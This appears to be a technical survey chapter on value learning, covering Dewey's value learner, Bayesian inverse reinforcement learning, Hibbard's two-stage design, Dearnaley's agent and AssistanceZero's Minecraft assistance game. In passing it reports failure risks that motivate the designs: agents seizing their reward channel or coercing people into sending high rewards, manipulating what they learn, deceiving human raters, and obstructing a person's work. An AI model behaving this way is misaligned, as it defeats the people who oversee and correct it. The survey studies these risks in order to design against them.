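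A utility function over histories would remove the need for a reward signal. But Dewey also observes that any agent can be described as maximising some function of this kind. Take an agent that follows a fixed rule $A$. Let the utility of a history be 1 if every action in it is the one $A$ prescribes, and 0 otherwise. An agent that maximises this function will follow $A$ exactly, whether that means playing chess, seizing its reward button or spinning in circles.

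AIXI is itself a utility maximiser, which weakens the claim that designers should replace rewards with utility functions. We cannot predict how an agent will behave just from knowing that it maximises a utility function. Any safety has to come from the particular function, and the designer still has to find a good one.

### Averaging over utility functions

Dewey's value learner has a pool $\mathcal{U}$ of possible utility functions and a rule that gives each function $u$ a probability $P(u\mid h)$ after any history $h$. With AIXI's beliefs and way of planning, it chooses

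$$a_t := \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\Bigl[\sum_{u\in\mathcal{U}}P(u\mid h_{1:m})\,u(h_{1:m})\Bigr]\,\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m}).$$

| Part of the rule | AIXI | Value learner |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Alternates between maximising and averaging | The same |
| Beliefs about percepts | The mixture $\xi$ | The same, or another predictor |
| Value of a complete history | $r_t+\dots+r_m$ | The average of $u(h_{1:m})$ over the pool |
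| What evidence can change | The weights of environments | Those weights and the probabilities of utility functions |

The probabilities in the bracket depend on $h_{1:m}$, the whole history up to the last step, most of which has not happened yet. The agent scores each possible future using the beliefs about the utility function that it would hold at the end of that future.

### Delivering a sandwich

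*Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post about Dewey's paper, uses the example of a drone delivering a sandwich to explain why learning the utility function matters. In the post, the drone's owner is equally likely to be at home or at work. Here we assume instead that the owner wants the sandwich at work with probability 0.7 and at home with probability 0.3. One utility function gives 1 for a sandwich at work and 0 for a sandwich at home, and the other does the reverse. The drone can find out which function is right, but doing so lowers its utility by 0.1.

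If the drone flies straight to work, it learns nothing, and the delivery is worth $0.7\cdot1+0.3\cdot0=0.7$. If it checks first, it will deliver to the right place in either case, which is worth

$$0.7\,(1-0.1)+0.3\,(1-0.1)=0.9.$$

So it checks. It would pay any price below 0.3, the probability that its best guess is wrong.

Now suppose that the drone scored every future with its present probabilities. Even after a check had shown that the owner was at home, it would value a delivery there at only 0.3 and flying to work at 0.7. The best plan that included a check would be worth 0.6, less than the 0.7 for flying straight to work, so the drone would never check what its owner wants.

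The drone doesn't strictly need a pool of utility functions. A single function that gives 1 for a sandwich that reaches its owner would produce the same behaviour. As the post points out, this is true of every value learner, because the bracket in Dewey's formula is itself a utility function over histories:

$$\hat u(h)=\sum_{u\in\mathcal{U}}P(u\mid h)\,u(h).$$

Heinisch's translation of utilities over worlds into utilities over histories has the same form. Learning a utility function therefore doesn't let an agent do anything that a maximiser of a fixed function could not do. It does change the designer's job, which is now to write a pool of candidates and a rule for choosing between them instead of writing $\hat u$ directly.

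### What the designer still has to supply

Dewey's agent can learn any utility function in its pool as long as someone tells it what counts as evidence. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(u\mid h)\propto P(u)\,P(\text{evidence in }h\mid u),$$

so the designer has to supply a prior over utility functions and a likelihood, which gives the probability of the evidence if $u$ is right.

AIXI needs no separate likelihood because each of its hypotheses predicts percepts. A utility function such as "a sandwich at work is worth 1" does not predict percepts, so it cannot determine the probability of a text message that reads "I'm at home". The designer has to connect the two, for example by assuming that the owner tells the truth 90% of the time. Checking is then worth $0.9-0.1=0.8$, which is still better than acting without checking.

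If the assumption is wrong, learning can make things worse. Suppose the drone checks an old calendar that it assumes is 90% reliable but that is right only half the time, wherever the owner is. The drone will believe the calendar and deliver correctly half the time, for an average of $0.5-0.1=0.4$, which is less than it would have averaged without looking. Unless its designer also allowed for unreliable calendars, the drone will never learn that this one is unreliable.

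Soares, in *The Value Learning Problem*, discusses two broad sources of evidence, labelled examples and a model of what the agent's operators prefer. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a likelihood that covers many more. They treat each piece of feedback as a choice $c$ that a person made from a set of options $C$:

$$P(c\mid u)=\frac{e^{\beta u(\psi(c))}}{\sum_{c'\in C}e^{\beta u(\psi(c'))}}.$$

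The function $\psi$ maps each option to something the agent might do. If a person is deciding whether to switch off a robot, for example, the options are "off" and "do nothing", which map to the robot stopping and the robot carrying on. The parameter $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better option. They choose at random when $\beta=0$ and almost always choose the better option when $\beta$ is large.

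The room from earlier shows how the formula works for rewards, observed choices and stated judgements. Suppose the agent considers two utility functions equally likely. "Looks tidy" depends only on the visible floor, while "is tidy" also counts mess under the bed. Let $\beta=2$.

### Rewards as evidence

Jeon and colleagues interpret a reward as a statement that the agent did better than the person expected, and a punishment as a statement that it did worse. Say the person expected a result worth 0.5 under either function, and the agent pushes all the mess under the bed. This is worth 1 under "looks tidy" and 0 under "is tidy". If the person rewards the agent, the likelihood is

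$$\frac{e^{2}}{e^{2}+e^{1}}\approx0.73$$

under "looks tidy" and 0.27 under "is tidy". The reward makes the agent think that appearances are what matter.

But this calculation assumes that the person saw the mess. If the designer's rule specifies that the person only glanced at the floor, the room would have looked equally good to them under both utility functions. The reward then has a likelihood of 0.73 under each function and gives the agent no evidence about hidden mess. AIXI would count the reward in full whether or not the person saw the mess.

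### Observed choices

An agent can also learn from what people do. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a person's reward function from their behaviour. This reward function serves as the unknown utility function $u$, and the agent never receives the rewards.

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), turned this into a problem of updating beliefs. The agent sees a list $D$ of states $s$ and the action $a$ the person took in each. In the form that researchers now use, the updated probability is

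$$P(u\mid D)\propto P(u)\prod_{(s,a)\in D}\frac{e^{\beta Q^*_u(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'}e^{\beta Q^*_u(s,a')}}.$$

Here $Q^*_u(s,a)$ is the return, according to $u$, from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards. The formula uses this instead of the immediate reward because people act with later results in mind. For example, someone who walks past one café to reach another is probably doing it for the second café, not because they enjoy the extra walk.

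Suppose the agent sees the owner tidy the room by hand and put everything in a cupboard, which takes effort that reduces the utility by 0.2. Under "is tidy", the cupboard is worth 0.8 and pushing things under the bed is worth 0, so the owner would choose the cupboard with a probability of 0.83. Under "looks tidy", the bed would be worth 1, and the probability falls to 0.40. A single observation raises the weight of "is tidy" from 0.5 to 0.67, and five raise it to 0.97. If $\beta$ were 0.1, five observations would raise it only to 0.56, because the agent would model the owner's choices as nearly random.

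Ramachandran and Amir further assume that the person is trying to maximise their total reward, and so doesn't explore, and that the person always follows the same policy. The agent also has to know the dynamics of the person's world.

The choice of prior also matters, and Ramachandran and Amir suggest a different one for each kind of problem. If most states hardly matter, the prior should favour rewards near zero. If the person is trying to reach a particular goal, it should favour a few high rewards and many low ones. For adventure games, they use a prior in which similar situations tend to have related rewards. For example, once the player has the treasure, two situations that differ only in whether a door is locked should have similar rewards.

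In tests on random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, the method learned from simulated experts that were good but not perfect. With a uniform prior, it recovered the rewards more accurately and produced better policies than an earlier algorithm that returned a single reward function. A single reward function can mislead because several may explain the same behaviour.

Ramachandran and Amir prove that an agent that has finished learning should maximise the average of the possible reward functions. Dewey's rule is the same when there is no future evidence. In the sandwich example, the average gives 0.7 for work and 0.3 for home, so an agent that used it would fly straight to work, while Dewey's formula would also give it a reason to keep learning.

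For years, such methods worked only on small problems, mainly because they had to solve a planning problem again for every reward function they considered. Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work in the other direction. A neural network learns a probability distribution over the values $Q^*$, and one step of arithmetic turns these into rewards:

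$$R(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\bigl[\max_{a'}Q^*(s',a')\bigr].$$

They used this to learn from demonstrations of driving, a lunar landing game and two Atari games. Theirs is the first Bayesian method to learn from raw pixels. The agent can also use its uncertainty to choose which situation to see demonstrated next.

Other likelihoods are possible. *Agents and Devices* (2018) applies the same approach to utilities over whole histories, in notation close to AIXI's, and assumes that the observed agent takes an optimal action with probability $1-\epsilon$. That rule ignores how much utility a mistake loses, whereas the exponential one makes mistakes with large losses rare. *Showing versus Doing* distinguishes between doing a task and showing a learner how to do it. A teacher might open the cupboard slowly and point to each shelf, and an agent that thought the teacher was only tidying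 might conclude that they valued pointing.

### Stated judgements

A person can also say what they prefer. If the owner picks a photograph of toys in the cupboard over one of toys under the bed, the likelihood of that choice is 0.88 under "is tidy" and 0.5 under "looks tidy", which gives both photographs the same utility. Jeon and colleagues translate a sentence such as "Do not go over the water" into the set of all routes that fit it and use the average utility of those routes.

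| Evidence | Likelihood if "looks tidy" | Likelihood if "is tidy" | New weight of "is tidy" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for hiding the mess, person saw everything | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| Reward for hiding the mess, person only glanced | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Owner uses the cupboard | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Owner says they prefer the cupboard | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.64 |

Every number in the table depends on the options the agent believes the person had. Jeon and colleagues warn that the agent may get these options wrong when nobody lists them. For example, if the owner's bed has drawers that reach the floor, nothing fits under it, so using the cupboard is no evidence of how the owner feels about hidden mess.

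The agent's own actions can affect all three kinds of evidence. Armstrong (2015) warns in *Motivated Value Selection* that the agent's current values may give it a reason to manipulate what it learns.

### Rewards that start the process

Potapov and Rodionov (2013), in *Universal Empathy and Ethical Bias for Artificial General Intelligence*, argue that an agent has to learn its values because nobody can give it safe ones at the start. Safe values involve concepts such as human happiness, and a newly built agent has no model of the world in which to express them. People could send it carefully chosen rewards instead, but it might then seize the reward channel or force people to send high numbers. Potapov and Rodionov conclude that the agent should value states of the world, with rewards used only to start the learning.

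AIXI has nothing to attach such values to, because each of its hypotheses is a single program for the whole history, with no separate part that stands for a room or a person. Potapov and Rodionov therefore want the agent to learn a shared representation $S$, a program that reconstructs each piece $f_i$ of the history from a short description $q_i$. The agent looks for the $S$ that minimizes the total length $\ell(S)+\sum_i\ell(q_i)$. The descriptions then serve as states. The agent learns from rewards how good these states are, then keeps those values and builds more abstract states on top of them.

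They tested the idea of keeping learned values in a small simulated world with ten levels of five states. One state was dangerous, and during training the agent received a "social" reward of −100 for the action there. Everything else gave random rewards between 0 and 1. After training, they replaced the random rewards with new ones and stopped sending social rewards to two of the three agents. The table shows how often each agent then reached the dangerous state in three versions of the world.

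| World | Still receives social rewards | Social rewards stop | Social rewards stop, but agent keeps learned values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | 2.1% | 30.2% | 2.1% |
| Random | 9.2% | 78.4% | 8.9% |
| Random, regular layout | 3.1% | 60.0% | 2.1% |

The agent that kept its learned values did about as well as the one that was still being taught. Potapov and Rodionov say this is unsurprising. The agent had already visited the dangerous state during training, and the experimenters told it which state it was in. The experiment doesn't test whether an agent can learn useful states from its percepts, or whether its values would still fit situations it had never encountered.

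In a second experiment, one agent had to work out what another wanted without seeing the other's actions. The first agent repeated the same action in a state for a while and counted how often it came back to that state. If the visits became more frequent, it assumed that the second agent liked the action. The second agent earned nearly as much reward as it did when the first agent was told those rewards directly.

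Potapov and Rodionov criticise Dewey for offering only a general framework, without the details needed to make an agent safe.

### Modelling the world before acting in it

People are bad at writing down their own values. In psychology experiments that Hibbard cites, men chose between photographs of two women's faces, and the researchers sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Many happily explained why they had chosen it. Hibbard compares writing down values to writing grammar rules for translation software, which improved when programmers let programs learn from large amounts of text instead. Values might be learnable in the same way.

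A powerful AI is safe only if it already knows human values, but learning them accurately takes a powerful AI. Hibbard, in *Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors* (2012), therefore splits the agent into two stages. The first stage doesn't act and only learns a model of the world, including the people in it. As in Hibbard's model-based design, it finds the single most probable program for its history. To learn how people respond to actions, it observes many simpler AIs, each of which talks to one person. Hibbard proves that the first stage will report its model accurately, because its only objective is to fit a history that is already over, and nothing it reports can improve the fit.

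The second stage acts. It judges a possible future by presenting it to the modelled people and asking each of them for a score between 0 and 1. Hibbard (2015), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, uses the average

$$u(z)=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d\in D}u_d(z),$$

where $z$ is a future and $u_d(z)$ is the score from the model of person $d$. The modelled people answer as they are when the second stage begins, so that the agent gains nothing by changing what people want.

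Asking for scores doesn't require anyone to describe their values in general. The designers also don't need to understand how the model works, because the agent questions the modelled people in ordinary language. Here the rule for evidence is that a future is as good as these people would say it is.

The designers still have to decide how to combine the answers. Suppose three people give one future scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and all give a second future 0.6. Both futures average 0.6. Hibbard's 2012 version applies a curve to each score, so that raising a low score counts for more than raising a high one. If the curve is a square root, the averages become 0.72 and 0.77, so the agent picks the second future. In his book, Hibbard also considers using only the lowest score, following the philosopher John Rawls, but he doubts that people would accept an AI that helped only the least contented.

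Potapov and Rodionov object that an agent's life cannot have two such stages, because people with new and unknown values keep being born. They also think the strict separation is unnecessary, because an immature agent's model of the world is too poor for it to form dangerous plans, so its values and abilities can grow together. Hibbard's design partly answers the first objection, since in the second stage the agent regularly learns a new model from its latest history. The second objection depends on the agent's values keeping up with its abilities, and Potapov and Rodionov's proposal does not guarantee this.

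### Whether people have utility functions

All of these designs assume that there is a utility function to learn. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala argues that no one has a satisfactory definition of human values and that the usual notion of a preference is not enough. Sotala would look for values in the mental representations the brain uses to evaluate things.

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. If Berlin is right, these values violate the completeness condition, and no utility function can represent them fully. Spizzirri argues that a designer who assumes such a function exists and uses data only to estimate it has already taken a position on what values are like. Eckersley, in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*,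 draws a similar conclusion from theorems in ethics about objectives that cannot be reduced to one another.

Hibbard replies that preferences must be complete and transitive to determine a best outcome, and that any such preferences can be represented by a utility function. People contradict themselves, but averaging over many people should filter out much of the inconsistency if their errors are independent. Averaging doesn't remove a bias that most people share. Asking people for a number between 0 and 1 also makes them compare things that Berlin thought they could not compare.

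Another reply appears in the comments on *What is ambitious value learning?*, a forum post about learning a utility function good enough for an AI to do better than people could alone. Its author suggests ranking every possible sequence of actions and finding a utility function for which the best one is optimal. Such a function exists even if people's actual behaviour is contradictory. But its existence is no more informative than Dewey's observation that every agent maximises something, and the hard part is the ranking. A commenter objects that ranking would involve many difficult judgements, by a standard that no one can describe. Someone's values may also depend on which arguments they happen to hear first. The author agrees that this would be a serious problem for any AI that maximises expected utility, not only for one that learns its utility function from people.

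A value learner can keep several utility functions in its pool instead of settling on one. This helps if one of them is right and the agent doesn't know which, but Berlin claims that none of them is. Suppose the agent gives a probability of one half each to a function that values only justice and one that values only mercy. A just decision scores 1 on the first and 0 on the second, a merciful one scores 0 and 1, and a compromise scores 0.6 on both. The agent will choose the compromise, because it averages 0.6 and the others average 0.5. The agent has then traded justice against mercy at a fixed rate, which Berlin said no one could justify.

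A designer could instead keep the two scores separate and discard only the options that are worse on both. Here that would discard none of the three options, so the agent would still have to choose among them. Spizzirri says that the agent must then use hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and that asking a person about every decision would be impractical for a system that makes very many.

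## Learning dynamics and utilities together in a bounded agent

Most of the value learners above have a model of the world before they start learning what people want. Ramachandran and Amir's agent has to know the dynamics of the person's world, and Hibbard's agent learns its model in a separate first stage. A newly built agent would know neither the dynamics nor the utility function. It would have to learn both from the same experience, because a person's choices depend on both what they want and what they expect their actions to do.

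### Two sets of theories

Roger Dearnaley, an engineer who works with language models, sketched an agent of this kind in a comment on *Idealized Agents Are Approximate Causal Mirrors*, a LessWrong post about how agents infer and plan. The agent resembles a version of AIXI with limited computing power, except that it learns its utility function. It keeps two sets of theories. One set predicts how the state of the world will change after each action. The other assigns each state something like a utility for each person, and includes a way to combine these utilities into a compromise.

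The agent revises both sets by approximate Bayesian updating. It runs experiments to reduce its uncertainty, starting with the most important questions. Meanwhile it tries to achieve what people want on the whole, and stays cautious about anything that either set leaves uncertain.

In AIXI's rule, the bracket $[r_t+\dots+r_m]$ holds the goal. Dearnaley calls it the goal slot and would fill it with value learning. The designer would have to tell the agent what a human is, and that humans are organisms with limited computing power that have preferences, but would not have to describe what people want.

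Dearnaley gives no equations, but standard Bayesian reasoning suggests what the beliefs would look like. Let $D$ be a theory of the dynamics and $u$ a theory of one person's utilities. The agent has seen some changes of state, from $s$ to $s'$ after action $a$, and some choices $b$ that the person made. Then

$$P(D,u\mid \text{data})\;\propto\;P(D)\,P(u)\prod P(s'\mid s,a,D)\prod P(b\mid s,D,u).$$

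The first product measures how well $D$ predicts the results of actions. The second measures how well $D$ and $u$ together predict the person's choices. Because the second product contains both theories, evidence can make the two sets dependent even if they start out independent.

A commenter in the same thread asked which algorithm would turn a huge collection of text into a model that an agent could search, and how a designer would get the agent to care about people's preferences as well as understand them. Dearnaley answers the first question by arguing that all working forms of machine learning approximate Bayesian updating and that this is enough for much of the theory, but agrees that someone would still have to engineer a specific implementation. Dearnaley's answer to the second is the goal slot, because the agent is built to maximise whatever the value learning produces.

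In a longer post, *Requirements for a STEM-capable AGI Value Learner*, Dearnaley considers only agents that act on their current understanding of human preferences while still learning to predict those preferences. Dearnaley confidently predicts disaster if people instead give an AI capable of scientific research a utility function they wrote themselves.

### A lever that gives tea or coffee

A small example shows how the two sets of theories interact. A drinks machine has one lever. Pulling it gives tea with probability 0.9 under theory D1 and 0.1 under theory D2, and otherwise gives coffee. The person using the machine wants either tea (U1) or coffee (U2). The agent considers all four combinations equally likely.

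The person knows how the lever works. They pull it with probability 0.9 if it favours the drink they want and 0.1 if it favours the other drink. The agent sees the person pull the lever and then sees tea come out.

| Combination | At the start | After the pull | After the tea |
|---|---|---|---|
| D1 and U1: lever favours tea, person wants tea | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.81 |
| D1 and U2: lever favours tea, person wants coffee | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
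| D2 and U1: lever favours coffee, person wants tea | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| D2 and U2: lever favours coffee, person wants coffee | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.09 |
| Total for D1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Total for U1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

After the pull, the agent still considers the lever equally likely to favour tea or coffee, and the person equally likely to want either. But it has learned that the lever probably favours the drink the person wants. When tea comes out, D1 becomes nine times as likely as D2, so the agent is now 82% sure that the person wants tea.

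If the agent had stored only the two totals after the pull, 0.50 and 0.50, it would have lost the evidence from the pull. The tea would still have raised D1 to 0.90, but U1 would have stayed at 0.50. To keep such evidence, an agent needs a weight for each combination of a theory of the dynamics and a theory of a person's utilities. With a thousand theories of each, there are a million combinations.

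The link is useful even before the tea appears. If the agent had to get the person a drink at that point, ordering tea from a café would be right with a probability of only 0.5. Pulling the lever again would give the person the right drink with a probability of

$$0.9\cdot0.9+0.1\cdot0.1=0.82.$$

The agent can help in this way without knowing what the lever does or what the person likes.

Other people's choices can also help the agent infer what the first person wants. Suppose no drink has come out yet, and a second person, who the agent knows wants coffee, looks at the machine and walks away. This person would walk away with probability 0.9 under D1 and 0.1 under D2, so their choice is as informative as seeing tea come out, and it raises the probability that the first person wants tea to 0.82. The same dynamics apply to everyone, so what the agent learns about the world from one person's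 choices helps it interpret another's.

All these numbers are based on the assumption that the people understand the lever. If the agent knew that the first person thought the lever worked the opposite way, then after seeing the same pull followed by the same tea, it would assign a probability of only 0.18 that they wanted tea.

### Choosing what to find out

Dearnaley's agent has to decide which experiments to run, and it must divide its attention between the two sets of theories. Suppose the agent has seen the pull and the tea, and has to order the person a drink for tomorrow, when the machine will be out of use. If it orders tea now, it has a 0.82 probability of being right. It could first pull the lever once more or ask the person, who answers correctly 90% of the time.

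If the agent pulls the lever and gets tea, its confidence that the person wants tea rises to 0.89. If it gets coffee, its confidence falls to 0.50. Ordering tea is at least as good as ordering coffee in both cases, so the result cannot improve the order. Asking the person can improve it, because the agent should switch to coffee if the person says "coffee". If the agent asks and follows the answer, its overall probability of being right is 0.90. The question is worth 0.08 and the extra pull is worth nothing, although the pull would teach the agent something about the machine.

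*Utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* argues that there is a slight flaw in the common intuition that an agent will be more careful if it is uncertain about its utility function. One reason to doubt the intuition is that the agent in the lever example delays only when it expects to learn something that could change its choice. If it could neither ask nor watch any further, it would order tea as promptly at a confidence of 0.51 as at 0.99. Dearnaley therefore adds caution separately, and in *Approximately Bayesian Reasoning* (January 2024) proposes choosing options by a lower bound on their utility instead of by the estimate.

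Dearnaley's main hope for such agents is that they would correct their own mistakes. *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* (February 2024) argues that a value learner that starts close enough to human values will move closer to them as it learns, an idea that Dearnaley finds in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. The designer would then only have to get the values roughly right at the first attempt. The post gives three requirements for this:

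- The agent has to be willing to change its utility function, and must not judge a new function by the present one.
- The process of change has to aim at what people want, and the agent has to care about that. It must therefore be roughly aligned with people already.
- Repeated changes have to make progress overall, without at some point taking the agent too far away to recover.

The agent with two sets of theories meets the first requirement by design. Its utility functions are hypotheses, so replacing one with another is ordinary learning, and Hibbard's proof that an agent will keep its utility function does not rule this out. To judge how close the agent would need to start, Dearnaley lists what it would have to know to follow the argument, including evolutionary theory and the basics of engineering design.

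The third requirement is harder, since the agent has to interpret people correctly to make progress. Suppose the agent starts out undecided about whether a person wants tea or coffee, and wrongly assumes that the person has the lever backwards. After the person pulls the lever once and gets tea, the agent is 82% sure that they want coffee. After a second pull and a second cup of tea, it is 98% sure. The person actually wants tea, so each pull has moved the agent further from the truth.

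### Fitting dynamics and rewards to the same behaviour

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning met a simpler form of this problem years earlier. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Simultaneous Estimation of Rewards and Dynamics*, Herman, Gindele and colleagues (2016) point out that earlier methods for handling unknown dynamics assumed either that the learner could collect extra data about them or that the demonstrations contained enough data.

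Demonstrations often don't contain enough information to learn the dynamics, because people show only the actions they choose. For example, a robot might see someone walk home every day by the longer of two streets. It can't learn about the shorter street from the changes of state it observes, because none of them happen there. But if the person is clearly in a hurry, the detour suggests that the shorter street is blocked. To use this clue, the robot has to estimate the dynamics and the person's rewards together.

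Herman and colleagues estimate the rewards and the dynamics together, using a single optimisation that adjusts both in small steps. The method accounts for how the person's policy determined which actions appear in the data. On an artificial problem and a task that required transferring what it had learned, the method needed less data and estimated both more accurately.

This kind of method looks for one best-fitting pair instead of keeping a weight for every pair. In the lever example, it would settle on D1 and U1 after the tea and ignore the 19% probability that another pair is correct. After the pull alone, two opposite pairs fit equally well, so it would have to pick one arbitrarily. An agent needs the probabilities to decide whether to ask another question.

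*Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments* (2014) instead uses the recorded steps to estimate directly how good each action is under a given reward function, without estimating the dynamics. It then finds the most probable reward function. The method needs no simulator and also applies to games in which the opponent is the unknown part. As with AIQI, the drawback for Dearnaley's purpose is that the agent would have no model to predict the results of untried plans.

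Even an agent that knew the dynamics perfectly could not learn all of a person's values from behaviour alone, because people care about far more than they can ever show by acting. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) calls this the value generalization problem. It proposes that people's values have a rational structure in which some values generate others, so a Bayesian model of a person's mind can infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. For instance, if the agent learns that someone drinks coffee to stay awake for a night shift, it can predict that they would not want decaffeinated coffee, even if they have never had to refuse it. This inference also needs the agent's theories of dynamics, because it depends on what caffeine does.

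### Finding a goal inside a learned world model

A more ambitious design would learn a general model of the world first and then search it for the person and their goal. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, a post from a 2022 training programme for alignment researchers, describes four components of such a design.

The first component is a world model, trained only to predict observations accurately. It represents the world at each step as a set of internal numbers called a latent state. The second, the "Agentometer", works with a program that recognises the human operator. Together they produce a probability distribution over the policies the operator may be following, according to the world model. The third, the "Utiliscope", turns this into a distribution over the operator's possible utility functions, which assign values to sequences of latent states. Once these three are good enough,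 the designers attach the fourth, a search for actions that lead to high-utility futures. The world model keeps improving after that, and the estimate of the utility function should improve with it.

The Utiliscope assumes that the operator is fairly good at getting what they want. It measures this by comparing the operator's policy $\pi$ with random policies $\pi'$:

$$g(\pi\mid u)=-\log_2\Pr\bigl[V_u^{\pi'}\ge V_u^{\pi}\bigr].$$

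Here $V_u^\pi$ is the expected utility, according to $u$, of following $\pi$ across all the worlds that might be real. If one random policy in 1,024 does as well as the operator, then $g$ is 10. The post combines this measure with a preference for simple utility functions:

$$P(u\mid\pi)\;\propto\;2^{-K(u)}\,2^{\,g(\pi\mid u)}.$$

This lets the agent separate a person's mistakes from their wishes. Suppose the operator likes a cup of tea every morning but sometimes forgets to make one. For the utility function "tea every morning", $g$ might be 10. A more complicated function, "tea every morning except on these particular dates", makes the operator look perfect and might raise $g$ to 20. If listing the dates takes 30 more bits, the simple function is still about a million times as probable, and the agent treats the missed mornings as lapses. If listing them took only 5 more bits, the complicated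 function would be 32 times as probable. According to the post, simplicity and skill may need different weights, and testing the method on simpler agents could help find the right balance.

Unlike most inverse reinforcement learning, which relies only on actions that the agent has seen, the design also uses the world model's predictions of what the operator would do in situations that have never occurred. These predictions can draw on whatever the world model has learned from psychology, neuroscience or moral philosophy.

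The design also has to find the operator inside the world model and calculate what would happen if a different policy controlled the operator's actions. No one knows how to do this when the world model is a large neural network, and one of the post's three contributors came to see this as the main difficulty in implementing the design. The Agentometer might also pick out something other than the operator, such as a chess program, which scores as a better agent than any human under this formula because it is very good at a very simple goal.

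The contributors implemented only a very small example, with short lists of possible utility functions, policies and environments, and an agent that was not part of its environment. A commenter doubted that the mathematics would be needed once researchers had tools to find every bundle of preferences in a world model, because they could then look at which one became active when the AI was talking to the operator.

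### Assistance games

In an assistance game, the agent and the person share a goal that only the person knows. These games date back to research from 2014 and 2016, and the 2016 paper called them cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) has the best-developed experiments.

At each step $t$ the world is in a state $s_t$. The person takes an action $a_t^H$ and the assistant takes an action $a_t^R$. The unknown goal is a set of parameters $\theta$, and both players try to maximise

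$$J=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}R(s_t,a_t^H,a_t^R;\theta)\Bigr].$$

The person's policy depends on $\theta$. The assistant's policy depends only on the history of states and actions, so it has to infer $\theta$ from what the person does. The assistant's success depends on the true goal, not on the person's approval. Laidlaw and colleagues see the incentive to deceive people as a weakness of training chatbots on human ratings, and they argue that this setup removes it. The setup also gives the assistant a reason to find out what the person wants.

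Earlier experiments used small grids with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues made a game based on Minecraft, in which a person and an assistant build a house out of blocks on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells. Only the person can see the plan of the house. There are about $10^{400}$ possible goals and more than 20,000 possible actions. A correct step, such as placing the right block, earns a reward of 1, and an incorrect step earns −1. If the assistant thinks that a block is right with probability $p$, placing it has an expected immediate reward of $2p-1$, so the assistant should usually act only when $p$ is above one half.

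Laidlaw and colleagues first tried PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that learns from rewards without planning. Early in training, nearly every block the assistant placed was wrong, and it learned to build little or nothing. Rewarding it only for its own actions made it slightly more active. They warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant might then gain by stopping the person from building so that it could place the blocks itself.

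The paper's algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates prediction from planning. It extends AlphaZero, which combines a neural network with a tree search and learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level. AlphaZero can simulate a move because it is given the rules and the goal of the game. In an assistance game, the result of a move also depends on what the person does next, and the reward depends on the hidden goal. AssistanceZero's network therefore makes four predictions from the history: which action the search will select, how much reward will follow, what the person will do next, and what the goal is, given as a probability for each type of block in each cell. The search uses these predictions to simulate possible futures, much as MC-AIXI-CTW uses its context trees.

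A separate probability for each cell can't express that two cells probably match, so it resembles the separate totals in the lever example. But the network predicts the goal again from the whole history instead of updating its old probabilities, so it can recover links between cells that the separate probabilities leave out. In one game, the assistant built the walls too high. When the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant worked out the correct height and broke the others.

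### The model of the person

An assistant in such a game also needs a model of how people behave, which serves as the likelihood $P(b\mid s,D,u)$. The assistant uses this model to infer a person's goal from their actions. Laidlaw and colleagues compared three kinds of model using records of five people building houses over 18 sessions.

The first kind assumes that people choose near-optimal actions for their goal. One of these models approximates the exponential rule that Jeon and colleagues use. The second kind is a neural network that learns to imitate the recorded actions. The third, called piKL, starts with the imitation network and adds a search for rewarding actions that stay close to what a human would do.

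The table shows each model's average log loss in predicting the actions of people building alone (lower is better) and the share of the house that the model finished in ten minutes. For the second and third kinds of model, it shows the version that learned from all 18 sessions.

| Model of the person | Log loss | Share of house finished |
|---|---|---|
| Noisily optimal, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
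| Optimal, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with search (piKL) | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | | 80% |

The models that assume near-optimal behaviour predicted real people worst by a wide margin and built much too fast. Imitation predicted them best but built too slowly, probably because small errors added up. The piKL model predicted almost as well and built at nearly human speed. Much of the theory of value learning relies on some version of the near-optimal assumption, so its failure even in a simple building game is a reason to doubt hand-written likelihoods.

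### How much the assistant helped

The next table shows the results with simulated people. The first three rows use an imitation model as the simulated person, and the last four use the piKL model, which builds more.

| Simulated person | Assistant | Share of house finished | Person's actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 70.8% | 200 | |
| Imitation | Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
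| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |
| piKL | None | 90.0% | 245 | |
| piKL | Predicts the person's next action | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| piKL | Also imitates an expert assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| piKL | AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The two competing methods in the piKL rows correspond to how programs such as GitHub Copilot complete code and to the first stage of training a chatbot on human examples. Laidlaw and colleagues did not compare AssistanceZero with full training on human ratings. Single moves in this game are hard to rate, since more than half of an assistant's actions are just steps from one place to another.

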